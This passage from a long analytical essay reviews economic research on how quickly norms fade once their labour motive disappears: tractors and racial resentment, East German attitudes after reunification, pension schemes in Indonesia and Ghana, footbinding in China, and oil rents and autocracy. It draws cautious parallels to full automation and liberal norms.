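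Their own estimates reveal a further problem. Tractor growth was associated with less racial resentment only where more than about 30 per cent of people had been enslaved. Where slavery had been rare, tractor growth was associated with more resentment and less support for affirmative action. So the gap between the two kinds of county narrowed partly because attitudes hardened where slavery had been rare. The labour explanation predicts that attitudes would soften in the old plantation counties, but it doesn't explain why whites elsewhere would become more hostile. Tractor growth may partly reflect some other difference between counties, such as the type of farming.

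If tractors did cause the change, the legacy faded quickly. A fall of between three-quarters and nine-tenths over the 73 years from 1935 to 2008 is two to three half-lives. Each half-life is therefore 23 to 37 years, even if the legacy in the other counties had not faded at all.

But those counties mechanised too. If they did so 25 years later and their legacy then faded at the same rate, the half-life would have to be only 8 to 12 years. That would imply that white opinion in Greenwood and Asheville differed by more than 100 percentage points in 1960, which is impossible. Steady decay also conflicts with the finding that younger whites show as strong a legacy as older ones.

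The timing of the civil rights movement might explain this. Planters who no longer needed cheap field labour by the 1950s had less reason to organise resistance to desegregation. Where planters still needed it, the conflict may have renewed the old attitudes and tied them to party loyalties, which parents could pass on even after mechanical cotton pickers arrived. Acharya and colleagues do not test this idea. If it is correct, a norm's survival depends partly on whether anyone with power still has a use for it when it is next challenged.

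The speed of this change is worrying for liberal norms, but its direction is more encouraging. A cruel norm seems to have weakened when the labour motive behind it ended, and full automation would likewise remove any reason to force people to work. In Domar's account, landlords let their serfs go when labour became cheap enough. However, Black workers displaced by tractors could move to cities where employers wanted them, and a fully automated economy would have no such places. Automation also would not remove the landowners' other reason for restricting the vote, which was to keep their taxes low.

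## East German attitudes after reunification

The plough and slavery studies compare places many decades after a norm lost its original reason, so researchers have to infer how fast the norm faded. They can measure this more directly in Germany. From 1949 to 1990 the east of the country was a communist state, the German Democratic Republic (GDR), which needed women's labour and promoted their employment. The GDR collapsed within a year, and the east took over West Germany's laws and welfare system. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that had followed West German households since 1984, added East German households in the spring of 1990.

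Economists have used this and other records to study two beliefs that the GDR encouraged: that the state should provide for people in need, and that mothers should have jobs. Neither is a liberal norm in the sense used here, but both were widely held, and after the GDR suddenly disappeared, researchers could still survey people who had grown up with them.

### A state that needed women to work

According to *Wind of Change?* (Boelmann, Raute and Schönberg, 2024), the GDR set out to bring more women into work in the 1950s, partly because it was short of labour and partly because equality between the sexes was an official aim. Women had a constitutional right to work from 1949, and by the end of the 1950s the government was telling them that work was a duty. In its ideology, mothers who stayed at home were parasites. The share of women in the labour force rose from 52 per cent in 1950 to 82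 per cent in 1970. Over the next two decades the government built more nurseries, gave mothers a year of paid leave and shortened their working hours.

West Germany favoured families with one earner. Until 1977, its civil code allowed a wife to take a job only as far as this was compatible with her duties to her marriage and family (Lippmann, Georgieff and Senik, 2019, *Undoing Gender with Institutions*). Childcare was scarce and school hours were irregular. A spouse without a job got public health insurance at no extra cost.

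### Support for state provision

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, studied what people expected from the state. In 1997 and 2002, the panel's interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted everyone who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state". They classed people as East or West German by where they had lived before reunification.

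In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. The gap was 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, but 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who had known the GDR only as children and young teenagers. This suggests that people came to support the system's principles by living under it, as they seem to do with democracy.

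Part of the gap arose because the east was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, so its residents had more to gain from a generous state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that these transfers explain about a quarter of the gap.

Between 1997 and 2002 the gap between East and West Germans' views shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln assumed it would keep shrinking at the same rate and concluded that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

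The arithmetic is right, but it relies on the strong assumption that the gap shrinks by the same amount every year. If it instead shrinks by the same fraction every year, as in the decay equation, its half-life is about 6 years for the question about people who need care, on which views converged fastest, and about 22 years for the question about families, on which they converged slowest. With a half-life of 22 years, nearly 30 per cent of the original gap would remain after 40 years, whereas a straight-line decline would have closed it by then.

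A gap in attitudes can close because people change their minds or because younger people replace older ones who die. To separate the two effects, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the comparison using only people who had answered in both years. The convergence was then about a third smaller on average, so they attribute two-thirds of the full convergence to people changing their minds and one-third to generational replacement. The split is rough, because the convergence hardly changed on one question and shrank by 63 per cent on another.

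So in this period adults were giving up beliefs they had held for much of their lives. The decay equation leaves this out because it models only change from one generation to the next. If adults revise their norms as readily once people's labour is no longer needed, liberal norms could weaken well before the generation that grew up with them has died.

### Why the forecast failed

The panel's interviewers asked the same questions again in 2017, and by then convergence had almost stopped on most of them. On provision for the sick, the gap between East and West Germans fell from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, a half-life of about 8 years. Over the next 15 years it fell only to 9.8, a half-life of about 73 years. If the gap had kept falling by the same number of points each year as it did between 1997 and 2002, it would have closed by about 2011. If it had kept falling by the same percentage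 each year, it would have been 3 points in 2017.

The gap between East and West Germans was still closing on provision for the unemployed. By 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought this was mainly the state's job. On the other four questions, the change since 2002 was too small to distinguish from chance.

People had also largely stopped changing their minds. The East-West gap on provision for the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample between 2002 and 2017, but by only half a point among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Nearly all the later convergence therefore came from younger people replacing older ones.

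The difference partly persisted among Germans born between 1990 and 1999. Those with a parent from the GDR were more likely to want the state to provide for families and for the old. On the other three questions, the difference was too small or uncertain to be meaningful. Being born in the east made no clear difference once the parents' origin was taken into account, which suggests that families shaped these views more than schools or neighbours did. But the sample had fewer than 900 people, and most young people with eastern parents also grew up in the east, so the two influences are hard to separate.

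One possible explanation for the slowdown is that people quickly revise their views about how well a system works once they have tried it, but change their views about what a decent society owes its members much more slowly. A half-life estimated from the first few years would then mostly reflect changes in the first kind of view. If liberal norms behave this way, a sharp fall in support for them soon after automation would not mean that they were about to vanish.

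Economic changes may also have contributed. In 2002 unemployment was about twice as high in the east as in the west, which gave East Germans a new reason to want state support.

The gap between East and West Germans narrowed partly because belief in state provision grew in the west, rather than because it decayed in the east. West Germans became more favourable to state provision on all five questions between 1997 and 2017. East Germans became less favourable at first, but after 2002 they too moved towards the state on every question except the one about the unemployed. In the terms used for the plough study, the common level *m*(*t*) was rising while the East German deviation *d*(*t*) shrank.

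### Women's work after the GDR

The same problem is clearer in the figures on women's work. The first two rows of the table cover all women, and the rest cover couples and mothers.

| Measure | East Germans | West Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force, 1989 | 89% | 56% |
| Women in the labour force, 2000 | about 80% | 65% |
| Working wives who earn more than their working husbands, 1991–2012 | 29% | 11% |
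| Working wives' housework on a weekday, 1991–2012 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Share of earlier earnings that first-time mothers had regained after seven years, about 2010 | 70% | 45% |

Between 1989 and 2000, the gap between East and West German women's labour-force participation fell from 33 points to about 15, which would imply a half-life of roughly 10 years. But participation had changed about as much among West German women as among East German women. In 2000, women in the east were still as likely as men to be in the labour force, while in the west women's participation was 16 points lower than men's. East Germans had not gone back to the idea that work was for men, even though the east had lost many jobs.

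Lippmann and colleagues looked for evidence of the norm that a husband should earn more than his wife in the behaviour of married couples who both had jobs. Wives generally do less housework as their share of the couple's income rises. In the west, however, a wife who starts to earn more than her husband does about 11 minutes more housework a day than this pattern predicts, as if to make up for breaking the norm. The couple's risk of divorce within five years also rises by about 3 percentage points. Lippmann and colleagues found neither effect among East German couples.

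Nurseries are still easier to find in the east, so these differences could come from institutions as well as beliefs. A 2011 survey of Berlin helps separate the two, because women throughout the city have access to much the same childcare. Women who had lived in the east before 1990, or whose mothers had, were about 12 percentage points more likely to have a job than women with western origins. The difference was similar in both halves of the city.

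Campa and Serafinelli (2019), in *Politico-Economic Regimes and Attitudes*, found that East German women are more likely than West German women to say success at work is important, and that East Germans in general are less likely to hold traditional views about the roles of men and women.

### The norm that travelled better

Boelmann and colleagues studied what happens to each norm when the people who hold it move. Using social security records covering half of all women born between 1946 and 1994, they compared mothers who had moved across the old border with local mothers who had similar careers before giving birth. Some of the comparisons were between mothers at the same workplace.

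East German women who had a child in the west went back to work sooner than their western colleagues. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be in regular employment, and the gap barely depended on how long they had lived in the west before the birth. West German women who had a child in the east behaved almost exactly like their eastern colleagues, and the resemblance was closer the longer they had lived there.

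Some women who had moved between east and west returned home before having a child. Four years after the birth, West Germans who had spent at least a year and a half in the east were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in regular employment than similar women who had never left the west. They had apparently kept some of what they had learned in the east. East Germans who returned from the west were no different from those who had stayed in the east.

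These comparisons could mislead if the people who move are unusual. For instance, an ambitious East German might be more likely to look for a job in the west. Boelmann and colleagues calculated how much such hidden differences could matter and found that the contrast between the two norms held even under extreme assumptions. However, their records cover work rather than beliefs, and a mother may return to her job because she needs the money.

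This asymmetry makes it hard to find a single half-life for norms. Two norms about the same subject, held by people of the same nationality at the same time, differed greatly in how long they lasted. A likely reason is that the East German norm gave women their own income and more independence, which they would be reluctant to give up whatever the government wanted. Boelmann and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, it supports the earlier expectation that most citizens would go on believing in their own right to vote, even if the owners of the machines did not.

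### East and West before the division

All these comparisons treat the division of Germany as a natural experiment, in which two similar populations happened to live under different systems. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that the populations already differed before the division. The Allies drew the border along the boundaries of old states and provinces, and statistics from the 1920s show differences between the two sides.

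In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 41 per cent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany and 25 per cent in the rest. The Communist vote was about twice as high in the east. In 1925, the share of women in the labour force was 38.5 per cent in the future east and 32.5 per cent in the future west. Eastern Protestants also went to communion less often than western Protestants decades before a communist government discouraged it.

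Migration then widened the differences between east and west. About a fifth of the east's population left for the west between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined and more often self-employed or in white-collar jobs. In surveys from 1991 to 2004, they wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Their departure would have left the east more supportive of a large role for the state even if communism had not changed anyone's views.

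Lippmann and colleagues had argued that east and west were alike. They calculate that 46 per cent of random divisions of Germany's regions would produce a gap at least as large as the one in 1933, when women made up 36 per cent of employees in the east and 33 per cent in the west. But they had data for only eight regions, so their test could easily miss a real difference. Becker and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it covers more than 850 counties.

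The findings on women's work still hold, but in weaker form. The East-West gap in women's participation was 6 points in 1925 and 33 points in 1989. The two figures use different definitions, but the 1989 gap is too large for the earlier one to explain most of it. Becker and colleagues agree that the GDR changed gender roles but think some studies exaggerate how much.

The size of the gap between East and West Germans' attitudes to the state is the least reliable finding. The age pattern is more reliable, because a difference dating from the 1920s would not obviously be larger among people who had lived longer under communism. The convergence of the 1990s is also hard to explain by old differences or by migration before 1961, because the same people were changing their answers. The estimate of how fast attitudes changed is therefore more reliable than the estimate of communism's original effect.

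Any differences between east and west that are older than the GDR would still affect the estimated half-life. Suppose that 5 of the 17.8 points in the 1997 gap on provision for the sick are older than the GDR and have not faded. The part due to communism then fell from 12.8 points to 4.8 by 2017, which gives a half-life of 14 years, compared with 23 for the whole gap. An old difference that never fades would also make convergence seem to slow down, because it makes up more of the gap as the newer part shrinks.

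Other attitudes do not appear to have converged at a common rate. Becker and colleagues report studies in which East and West Germans' trust in public institutions became similar after reunification, but their trust in other people did not. Their views on the roles of men and women did not converge either. Students in the eastern city of Magdeburg and the western city of Essen played games that measured fairness and cooperation in 1995 and 2009, and the differences between the two cities' students did not narrow.

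### Replacement compared with neglect

Reunification gave East Germans a new government, new employers and new political parties, and about four-fifths of their fellow citizens had grown up under the West German system. People who adapted could earn more. These changes should have made East Germans' old expectation that the state would look after them fade faster than if the GDR had only stopped promoting it.

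Some of the new conditions had the opposite effect. Unemployment made state support more attractive, and the welfare system that East Germans joined was generous. Without a comparable population that kept its old institutions but lost their sponsor, nobody can tell which influence was stronger. The half-lives measured here could therefore underestimate or overestimate how long norms would last in a society that merely neglects them.

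Liberal norms would probably be neglected at first, because schools and courts would not change the day machines could do all useful work. The fast changes of the 1990s are a better guide to what might happen later if a government replaced those institutions and rewarded people for thinking differently.

The norm that mothers should work survived reunification in East Germany, but this is a weaker precedent than it seems for liberal norms outlasting the need for people's labour, because East German women could still find other employers, as could the Black workers whom tractors displaced.

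## Customs that disappeared within a generation: kinship in Indonesia and Ghana, footbinding in China

Some customs fade much faster than the attitudes in the earlier cases. After Indonesia and Ghana introduced state pensions in the 1970s, the custom of one child staying home to look after the parents weakened among children who grew up afterwards. In China, mothers had bound their daughters' feet for centuries, but in some places they stopped within about twenty years.

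### Why one child stayed at home

In many societies, custom decides where a couple lives after the wedding. The *Ethnographic Atlas*, the database used in the plough study, records such a custom for 1,235 peoples. Among 71 per cent of them, couples traditionally lived with the husband's parents (*patrilocality*), and among 16 per cent they lived with the wife's (*matrilocality*). The rest expected couples to set up their own home.

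Bau (2021), in *Can Policy Change Culture?*, argues that these customs helped parents who had no pensions and few safe ways to save, because a child who stayed would support them in old age. The customs also gave parents a reason to pay for that child's schooling, since they would share in the child's later earnings. Parents had less to gain from educating a child who would move away.

School records fit this account. In Indonesia, girls from matrilocal peoples were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be in school, relative to their brothers, than girls from other peoples, which adds up to 0.14 to 0.38 extra years of schooling. In Ghana, boys from patrilocal peoples had a similar advantage over their sisters, about 0.18 years of schooling.

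### What the pensions changed

In 1977 Indonesia started a savings scheme called Astek for employees of firms with more than 100 workers. Employees paid in 1 per cent of their earnings, employers added 1.5 per cent, and workers received a lump sum when they retired at 55 or later. Nearly two million people had joined by the end of 1983. Bau estimates that about 23 per cent of children came to live with someone in the scheme.

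To measure its effect, Bau compared women by age, by province and by whether they came from a matrilocal people. Girls under 6 in 1977 could spend most of their childhood under the scheme, while those over 12 had largely grown up without it. Some provinces had far more pension offices than others, and only matrilocal peoples expected daughters to stay with their parents. If pensions weakened the custom, it should have declined most among younger women from matrilocal peoples in provinces with many offices.

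The 2010 census shows this pattern. Among married women from matrilocal peoples who were under 6 in 1977, Bau estimates that the scheme reduced the share living with their parents by about 7 percentage points and the share who had finished secondary school by 5 points. Schooling was rising throughout Indonesia, so theirs rose less than it would have without the scheme. The estimates for men from the same peoples, who were not customarily expected to stay with their parents, were smaller and could be due to chance.

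The custom weakened but did not disappear. In a household survey from 2000 and 2007, women from matrilocal peoples were still 6 points more likely than other women to have a parent living with them or with a sister. Bau adds the 7 points to these 6 and concludes that the gap was at least 13 points before the scheme. A fall from 13 to 6 in one generation gives a transmission rate of 0.46 and a half-life of about 22 years. But the sum combines two different measures of living together. A simpler comparison using only women from matrilocal peoples shows a decline of 2.1 points, which would make the half-life nearly 60 years.

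Almost all of the decline occurred in the one-third of provinces with the most pension offices. Bau suggests that families also respond to what their neighbours do. Once enough families give up the custom, the others face less disapproval for doing the same, and a daughter who plans to stay with her parents is more likely to marry a man who objects to this.

The change also came early. Girls born between 1969 and 1971, who were 6 to 8 when the scheme began, clearly lost secondary schooling. Most of their parents would not retire for many years, so the expectation of a pension seems to have been enough to change what parents did.

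Ghana's scheme, which began in 1972, covered firms with at least five workers. Men from patrilocal peoples who were 12 or younger then became about 1.5 percentage points less likely to live with their parents as married adults, compared with the change among men from other peoples. They also became about 3 points less likely to have finished primary school. This evidence is weaker because Bau had no record of where the scheme spread first. Something else that affected younger men from patrilocal peoples, such as the economic crisis of the early 1980s, could have contributed. Comparing men with women helps rule this out for schooling, but Bau could not use that method for living arrangements.

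### How quickly footbinding ended

Footbinding in China usually began when a girl was about five. Her mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly in cloth. The harshest form also broke the arch and left a foot about 10 centimetres long. The custom probably began at the imperial court around the tenth century. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the area (Mackie 1996, *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*). The Manchu emperors tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847.

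Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet was 99 per cent in 1889, 94 in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls growing up at each date, because many older women could not have undone the damage. Even if "zero" meant 1 per cent, the half-life after 1899 would be about three years. In Taiwan, the share among women of the Hoklo majority fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, a half-life of about six years.

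Footbinding lasted longer in villages far from the coast, where mothers were still binding their daughters' feet in the 1920s and 1930s, after decades of famine, rebellion and civil war.

### Spinning and factory thread

Drawing on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women, Bossen and Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that footbinding was a way to make young girls sit still and work with their hands. A girl kept from running about could spin cotton, weave cloth or make straw hats for her family to use or sell. Once factories made thread and cloth more cheaply, her work was worth little and her mother had no reason to bind her feet.

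One of these women, an eighty-year-old from Shaanxi province, told Bossen and Gates that her mother bound her feet when she was seven, saying that no family would want a bride with big feet. Her mother then sat her down to spin. She later spun for neighbours, who paid her in money or steamed bread. Her account supports the labour explanation, but the reason her mother gave was marriage.

*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) tested the labour explanation with two surveys, one of 4,973 women in Sichuan and one of 2,710 women in 11 other inland provinces. Of those born before 1943, 57 per cent had had their feet bound at some point. Girls who made handicrafts for sale, wages or barter were 24 per cent more likely to have bound feet than other girls in the 11 provinces, and 5 per cent more likely in Sichuan. The Sichuan result is statistically robust.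 The result for the 11 provinces became too uncertain to rule out chance when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, perhaps because different crafts mattered in different regions.

Another of their results fits poorly with the labour explanation. Overall, girls with bound feet spun about as much cotton each day as other girls, though they should have spun more if binding made girls work harder. This comparison covers only 137 women, who were recalling work they had done more than half a century earlier. Binding might also have made girls start younger or work more regularly without increasing their daily output.

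Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips think footbinding ended in each area when railways, better roads or dredged rivers brought in cheap factory goods. Some women remembered when raw cotton sold for more than the thread they could spin from it. The arrival of factory goods at different times would explain why the custom ended at different times in different counties, but Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips did not include the date when factory thread reached each county in their statistical tests.

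### A pledge between families

Mackie explains the end of footbinding as the collapse of a marriage convention. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. Even parents who hated the custom followed it, because a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's chances of a good marriage.

Families could abandon footbinding by stopping together. Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the daughters had possible husbands among other members' sons. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Campaigners also told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, which many had not known.

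A small group of families could be enough to start the change. Suppose that parents value a good marriage for their daughter at 100 and the harm of binding at 20. Binding is then worth 80 to them, while leaving her feet unbound is worth nothing if no family will accept her. If 50 families make the pledge, their daughters have fewer men to choose from, and a typical match might be worth 85. All 50 families are then better off than before, even if thousands of others continue binding. Each new member widens the choice of partners, until families outside the group do better by joining it.

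This could explain why the emperors' bans had failed. The bans threatened parents with punishment but did not provide their daughters with husbands. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had independently used the same kind of pledge to give up female genital cutting, as his theory had predicted. The Senegalese case shows that pledges can work, but not how much they contributed in China.

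Mackie doubts that economic modernisation ended footbinding, because the practice disappeared from Chinese cities between about 1895 and 1912, while other changes in marriage came later and more slowly. Parents still arranged 54 per cent of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938. But the labour explanation requires only that thread became cheaper, which could have happened long before young people began to choose their own spouses.

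### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Coastal cities are little help in choosing between the two explanations, because factories, campaigns and bans arrived there at about the same time. Researchers would need to know when cheap factory thread reached each village, when any families there made a pledge, and when mothers stopped binding. It would support the labour explanation if binding ended soon after the thread arrived in villages without a pledge, and Mackie's if it ended after a pledge in villages where hand spinning still paid well. If work was the reason, families whose daughters spun for money should also have stopped last, whereas if marriage was the reason, families that married into one another should have stopped at about the same time, whatever work their daughters did.

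Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who had heard of a ban on footbinding were as likely to have bound feet as those who had not. This casts doubt on whether the bans worked, but the analysis does not cover the pledges. It is also a weak test of the bans, because it compares women within the same county, where officials could have fined families whether or not their daughters knew about the law.

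Research is mixed on whether footbinding improved women's marriage prospects. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips cite earlier work in which most women with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry, or to marry into a richer family. Mothers may have been wrong about the benefits, but a convention can survive on mistaken beliefs if nobody dares to test them. The women studied also married when the custom was already declining, so any penalty for natural feet may have been larger in their grandmothers' time.

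Taiwan provides the best test, because it was a Japanese colony with detailed censuses. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, studied the growth of sugar farming there between 1905 and 1915. A given area of sugar cane needed 79 days of women's work a year, compared with 16 for rice, and women with bound feet found farm work hard. Among women whose feet had ever been bound, the share who had unbound them rose from 0.7 to 63 per cent over the same decade. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of land under cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 19 percentage points.

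Farmers chose whether to grow cane, and those who did may have had more modern views to begin with. Cheng and colleagues therefore used only the differences in cane farming predicted by railways that sugar companies had built. These railways carried only cane, so they are unlikely to have changed people's views except through cane farming. The colonial government banned binding girls' feet in 1915, the same year as the second census, so the total may include some women who were responding to the ban. But an island-wide ban would not obviously have had more effect in sugar districts.

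Cheng and colleagues also found evidence for the marriage explanation. Men from Taiwan's Hakka minority did not look for wives with bound feet, and Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka lived nearby. The share of Hoklo women with bound feet dropped sharply once the Hakka made up about 6 per cent of a village or district, as expected if the custom had a tipping point. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) also find that both marriage and labour motives played a part in China. Binding was more common where men had more chance to rise in society, which increased competition for husbands, and less common where families lost more by giving up women's labour.

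The explanations are compatible. A family that no longer earned money from spinning had less to lose by joining a pledge, so fewer families would have been needed to start one. But the explanations differ greatly on how long footbinding outlasted its purpose. If its purpose was to keep girls at the spinning wheel, footbinding ended within years of losing that purpose. Mackie thinks it began as a way for emperors to keep their many consorts faithful. On that view, it spread to ordinary families who had no such purpose, lasted among them for centuries, and then collapsed in a generation.

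Taiwan is also an imperfect guide to what happens when a norm merely loses its purpose, because sugar farming gave women a new reason to abandon footbinding, on top of anything that had weakened the old reasons for it. The villages where factory thread replaced hand spinning are closer to what full automation would create.

### Why surviving customs are a biased sample

Researchers often start with a difference that exists today and look for its origin in the past. Cheng and colleagues note that the gender norms in such studies tend to persist after the conditions that produced them have changed. This is partly because researchers who work this way have no reason to study a custom that has left no trace.

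Suppose that 100 customs lost their purpose a century ago. Eighty of them fade with a half-life of 15 years and twenty with a half-life of 150 years. Today, 1 per cent of the original difference remains for each of the eighty, and 63 per cent for each of the twenty. If researchers can detect a difference only when at least a quarter of it is left, they will find only the twenty slow customs. They will correctly measure a half-life of 150 years for each custom they find, even though most of the 100 customs faded ten times as fast.

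The studies of the plough, the Indian ports and American slavery all have this problem. Their estimates of how long norms last may be right for the norms they studied but far too long for norms in general. Norms that end suddenly can attract attention too, and footbinding is a popular example partly because it ended so fast.

A fairer method is to start with an event that removes the purpose of some norms, then follow all of those norms, whether or not they survive. Bau's study and the research on German reunification come closest. Their results still vary widely, and even the two East German norms faded at very different speeds.

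### Household customs and the right to vote

Liberal norms would probably take longer to disappear than these customs did, because they have defenders the customs lacked. A mother could stop binding her daughter's feet without asking a court or parliament, and her daughter benefited. The pledge Mackie describes could spread because nearly everyone who joined was better off, which would not be true of giving up the vote. Voters can also defend liberal norms through courts, parties and elections for as long as these still work.

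Yet a few people might be able to abandon a norm together even if most people would be worse off. The campaign against footbinding had to recruit hundreds of thousands of members, but if a small number of people owned most of the machines, they could agree far more easily to stop respecting other people's votes. The failed bans on footbinding also suggest that a law has little effect when the people who must carry it out expect everyone else to ignore it.

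The decline in girls' schooling in Indonesia is the closest parallel to the loss of the labour incentive. Parents spent less on their daughters' education once they expected to depend on them less, even though parents presumably cared much more about their daughters than owners care about strangers. The average fall was 5 percentage points, but fewer than a quarter of children lived with someone in the scheme. If the whole effect was in those households, the fall there was roughly 20 points.

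Girls may also have been worse off in some ways when footbinding ended. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022), a forum post about the custom, reports that some scholars think women's status fell as footbinding declined, and that one notes an apparent increase in the killing of infant girls. They attribute this to economic conditions. If the labour explanation is correct, cheap thread removed a reason to cripple girls but also made them less valuable to their families. Full automation could likewise remove a reason to mistreat workers while making them less valuable.

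## Oil income and governments that do not need taxpayers

The earlier cases mostly concern how long ordinary people keep a norm. Oil states offer more evidence on how rulers behave once they no longer need the people they govern, because a government that owns enough oil can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing the population. Economists call such income *rent*. It comes from owning something scarce and needs little work from most people. Drago and Laine's argument about an "intelligence curse" is based on a comparison with oil states.

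The political *resource curse* is the claim that oil harms democracy. Researchers have often tested two different claims under this name: that oil helps autocracies survive, and that it brings down democracies. Most of the evidence is about autocracies, but the countries with the most liberal norms to lose are democracies.

### How oil income can replace consent

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with large oil rents could grow without taxing its citizens and use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

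In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross describes several ways it might. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep unions or business associations from becoming independent of it. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may not create the educated, specialised workforce that gives people bargaining power elsewhere. This mechanism is the closest to the labour argument.

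Oil also makes power more valuable to whoever holds it. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) model a ruler who decides how much to spend on staying in office. Suppose that bribes and police costing 20 would raise the ruler's chance of keeping power for the next ten years from 50 to 70 per cent. If power brings in 5 a year, the better odds are worth 10 (20 per cent of 50), so the ruler should risk a fair election instead. If oil raises the income to 50 a year, the better odds are worth 100, and the ruler should pay for the bribes and police.

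Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region often caused revolts but did not lead to demands for democracy. If Waterbury is right, low taxes cannot be the main reason oil states there are autocratic.

### Does oil keep autocracies in place?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's score five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This fits the labour argument, because farming employs many more people and brings governments less rent.

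His tests of the mechanisms were less conclusive. Oil's estimated effect fell by 17 per cent when he allowed for how much governments relied on ordinary taxes, by 7 per cent when he allowed for government spending, and by 6 per cent for military spending, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between countries.

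Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred a 2011 article, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, on the objection that oil states may be autocratic for reasons older than oil. They followed countries from as early as 1800 to 2006 to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they found this pattern in only 8. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

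Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. If oil income frees rulers from depending on their citizens, it should have done so mainly after this change.

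The table gives the annual percentage chance that a country would become a democracy. Andersen and Ross first define an oil producer as a country with more than $100 of oil income per person, then repeat the comparison with a threshold of $500.

| Period | Above $100 | Below $100 | Above $500 | Below $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56 | 3.70 | 0.74 | 3.51 |

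At the later rates, half of the autocracies with little oil would become democracies in about 18 years. This would take about 44 years for autocracies with more than $100 of oil income per person, and about 93 years for those with more than $500. The last figure is probably based on very few transitions, because only 11 countries were above $500 in 1970.

The table also helps explain why Haber and Menaldo found no curse. Oil states became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, so comparing them with their own past makes oil look harmless. But other countries democratized much faster. As in the plough study, a change common to all countries can hide a growing gap between two groups.

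The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They think both figures are too low, because the calculation includes democracies, on which they expect oil to have no average effect.

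Oil production can depend on politics, since rich democracies invest more in extracting oil. In *More oil, less democracy* (2011), the economist Kevin Tsui therefore used the dates and sizes of major discoveries, which depend more on geology. He estimates that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq has, leaves a non-democratic country's democracy score about 15 percentage points lower after three decades than it would otherwise be, which is the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The abstract of Tsui's journal article gives a figure of almost 20 points and describes the estimates as less precise when oil is measured per person. Few countries have close to 100 billion barrels. If the effect is proportional, a discovery of 10 billion barrels would lower the score by only 1.5 to 2 points.

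Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning in which Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf monarchies bias the comparison, since these are in the data only because they survived as separate states. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, the evidence for a curse disappears.

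Ross's original results partly support them. When he allowed for whatever else the countries of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, oil's estimated effect fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. Other methods also give weaker results. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil rents on political rights or civil liberties. But in his 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross still considers there to be robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

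Oil income has probably helped some autocracies survive since about 1980, particularly in the Gulf. But it has not done so everywhere, and governments that do not need taxpayers do not always keep them out of power.

### Does oil bring down democracies?

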